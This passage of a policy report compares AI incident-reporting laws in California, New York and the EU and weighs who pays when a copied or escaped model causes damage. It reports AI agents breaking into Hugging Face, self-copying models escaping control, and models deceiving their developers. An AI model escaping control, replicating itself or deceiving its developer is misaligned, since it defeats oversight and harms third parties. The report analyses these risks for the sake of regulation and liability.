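California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control. The term also covers catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in property damage from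 a single incident, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

A developer could therefore have its weights stolen and have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face also injured nobody, so it would be reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. Newsom's September order asked agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend the duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

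New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version legislators passed in 2025 covered the theft, accidental release or escape of weights if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's narrower definitions. Its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

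The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. A voluntary code sets out one way to meet them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, companies report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. This explicitly includes the theft of weights and a model copying itself out, whether or not anyone is hurt. Companies that have not signed the code must still comply with the Act, but not necessarily by the code's deadlines.

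| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights with no injury | Generally not reportable | Generally not reportable | Reportable if a serious breach |
| Loss of control with no injury | Reportable only in some cases of deception or catastrophic damage | Same as California | Reportable if it leads to a serious breach or other listed harm |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a breach |
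| Copies by the deadline, if one copy doubles every three days | 32 | 2 | 3 |

The EU code best fits the problem of lost copies. With Bt10 and LL601, other companies needed to know about the escape before anyone could show that it had done harm, because they had to start testing. A rule that applies only after an injury would delay that testing.

Telling a regulator may not be enough, though. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials may pass the reports to other parts of government, but the laws do not require them to warn the hosting sites and cloud providers that could look for a copy. Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a security hole, but the agencies could still circulate a fingerprint of the model without explaining how it got out.

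Neither state law requires a developer to search for a lost copy or pay others to do so. Large developers must publish a plan for responding to critical incidents, but they decide what it contains. The EU code calls for companies to report what they have done and what they recommend authorities do.

Federal law could replace some of these rules. Anthropic's draft bill would require large developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on incident reporting (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A separate draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A single national rule would be simpler, but if it kept California's definition of an incident, developers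 would still not have to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone.

### Who could recover their losses

No court appears to have decided who pays when a copied model escapes and causes damage. The crop rulings are only a rough guide.

Suppose a self-copying model wipes the delivery records of a warehouse company, and 50 shops receive no goods for a week. Under the economic loss rule, the shops would probably recover nothing because they lost only sales. The warehouse company would have a better claim if the court treated its records as property. The rice cases would also help the company, because farmers could count the work of cleaning their equipment as physical harm and then claim for much larger market losses. The company could make a similar argument if it had to clean its computers.

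A fingerprint could help people harmed by an AI copy trace it to its developer, as the DNA test helped rice farmers trace LL601 to Bayer. The farmers never had to prove how LL601 escaped, because Bayer had grown it only in trials. Similarly, if only one developer had ever held a model's weights, any copy elsewhere must ultimately have come from that developer. This argument fails for open models, and for closed models whose weights several partners hold without distinct marks.

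An AI developer whose model weights are stolen could argue that the theft broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the damage. Bayer could not blame the researchers who ran its trials in this way, because it had chosen them. Someone harmed by the stolen copy would reply that security is supposed to prevent theft. That reply seems persuasive if the developer left an obvious weakness, but less so if a foreign intelligence service broke through good defences.

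The victim also has to show that this model did the damage. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the July break-in. A smaller company with poor records might know that something had attacked it but have no copy of the model to fingerprint.

California is trying a different approach. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. Bonta called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The state says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had publicly reported only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it (CBS News, *California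 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has tested the allegations.

The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI companies. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each company would pay $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total might be much higher if the court counted violations differently. An order to end the nuisance could matter more, because it might force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. But the StarLink and rice rulings conflict on public nuisance.

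### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Rice farmers had to persuade juries that Bayer had been careless. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the damage even if it had been careful.

Most current American proposals stop short of that. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would apply the federal computer-hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would be liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. If a copy is running by itself on a stranger's device, perhaps nobody knowingly started it, and the victim would have to rely on the claim against the developer. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make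 it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

A pending New Jersey bill would impose strict liability, but only for chatbots. A provider would have to pay for injuries to a user even if it had taken all reasonable care and had no contract with that user, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill might not help the warehouse, which never used the model that attacked it.

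The rice lawsuits are a good argument for strict liability, because farmers needed years of litigation and millions of Bayer's documents to show carelessness. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their own security. Strict liability would also discourage them from running risky tests, since they would have to pay for any escape. Hawley argues that companies should not be able to call their products potentially uncontrollable and then avoid responsibility for the harm.

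On the other hand, strict liability could make a developer pay for a crime it had done everything reasonable to prevent. It could also discourage companies from admitting an escape, unless the law reduced what they owed if they reported promptly, as EPA did for Syngenta. People who release open models would face a particular problem, because they cannot control what others do with the models. President Trump has also argued against new AI rules in general, saying they could hold back American technology.

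The case for strict liability is strongest when a model escapes from its developer's own tests. Outsiders gain nothing directly from the test, don't know it is happening and have little chance to protect themselves, as was true of rice farmers near a field trial. The case is weaker when the weights are stolen, because a duty to take reasonable precautions would avoid making the developer liable for every crime.

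Neither rule helps if the developer cannot pay. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 1 percent chance each year of letting a model escape and cause $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. But the company can lose only the $50 million it owns, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 million a year on security, even if that removed the danger.

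Compulsory insurance could close this gap. If the company had to carry $1 billion of cover, an insurer would need to charge at least $10 million a year on average and could offer a discount for better security. The California and New York laws do not require such insurance. Insurers would struggle to set a price, because they have almost no data on past losses and one security flaw might produce claims from many customers at once. American nuclear operators have had to carry liability insurance since 1957, but Congress limited how much they could owe. A similar limit for AI might make cover available but leave victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above the limit.
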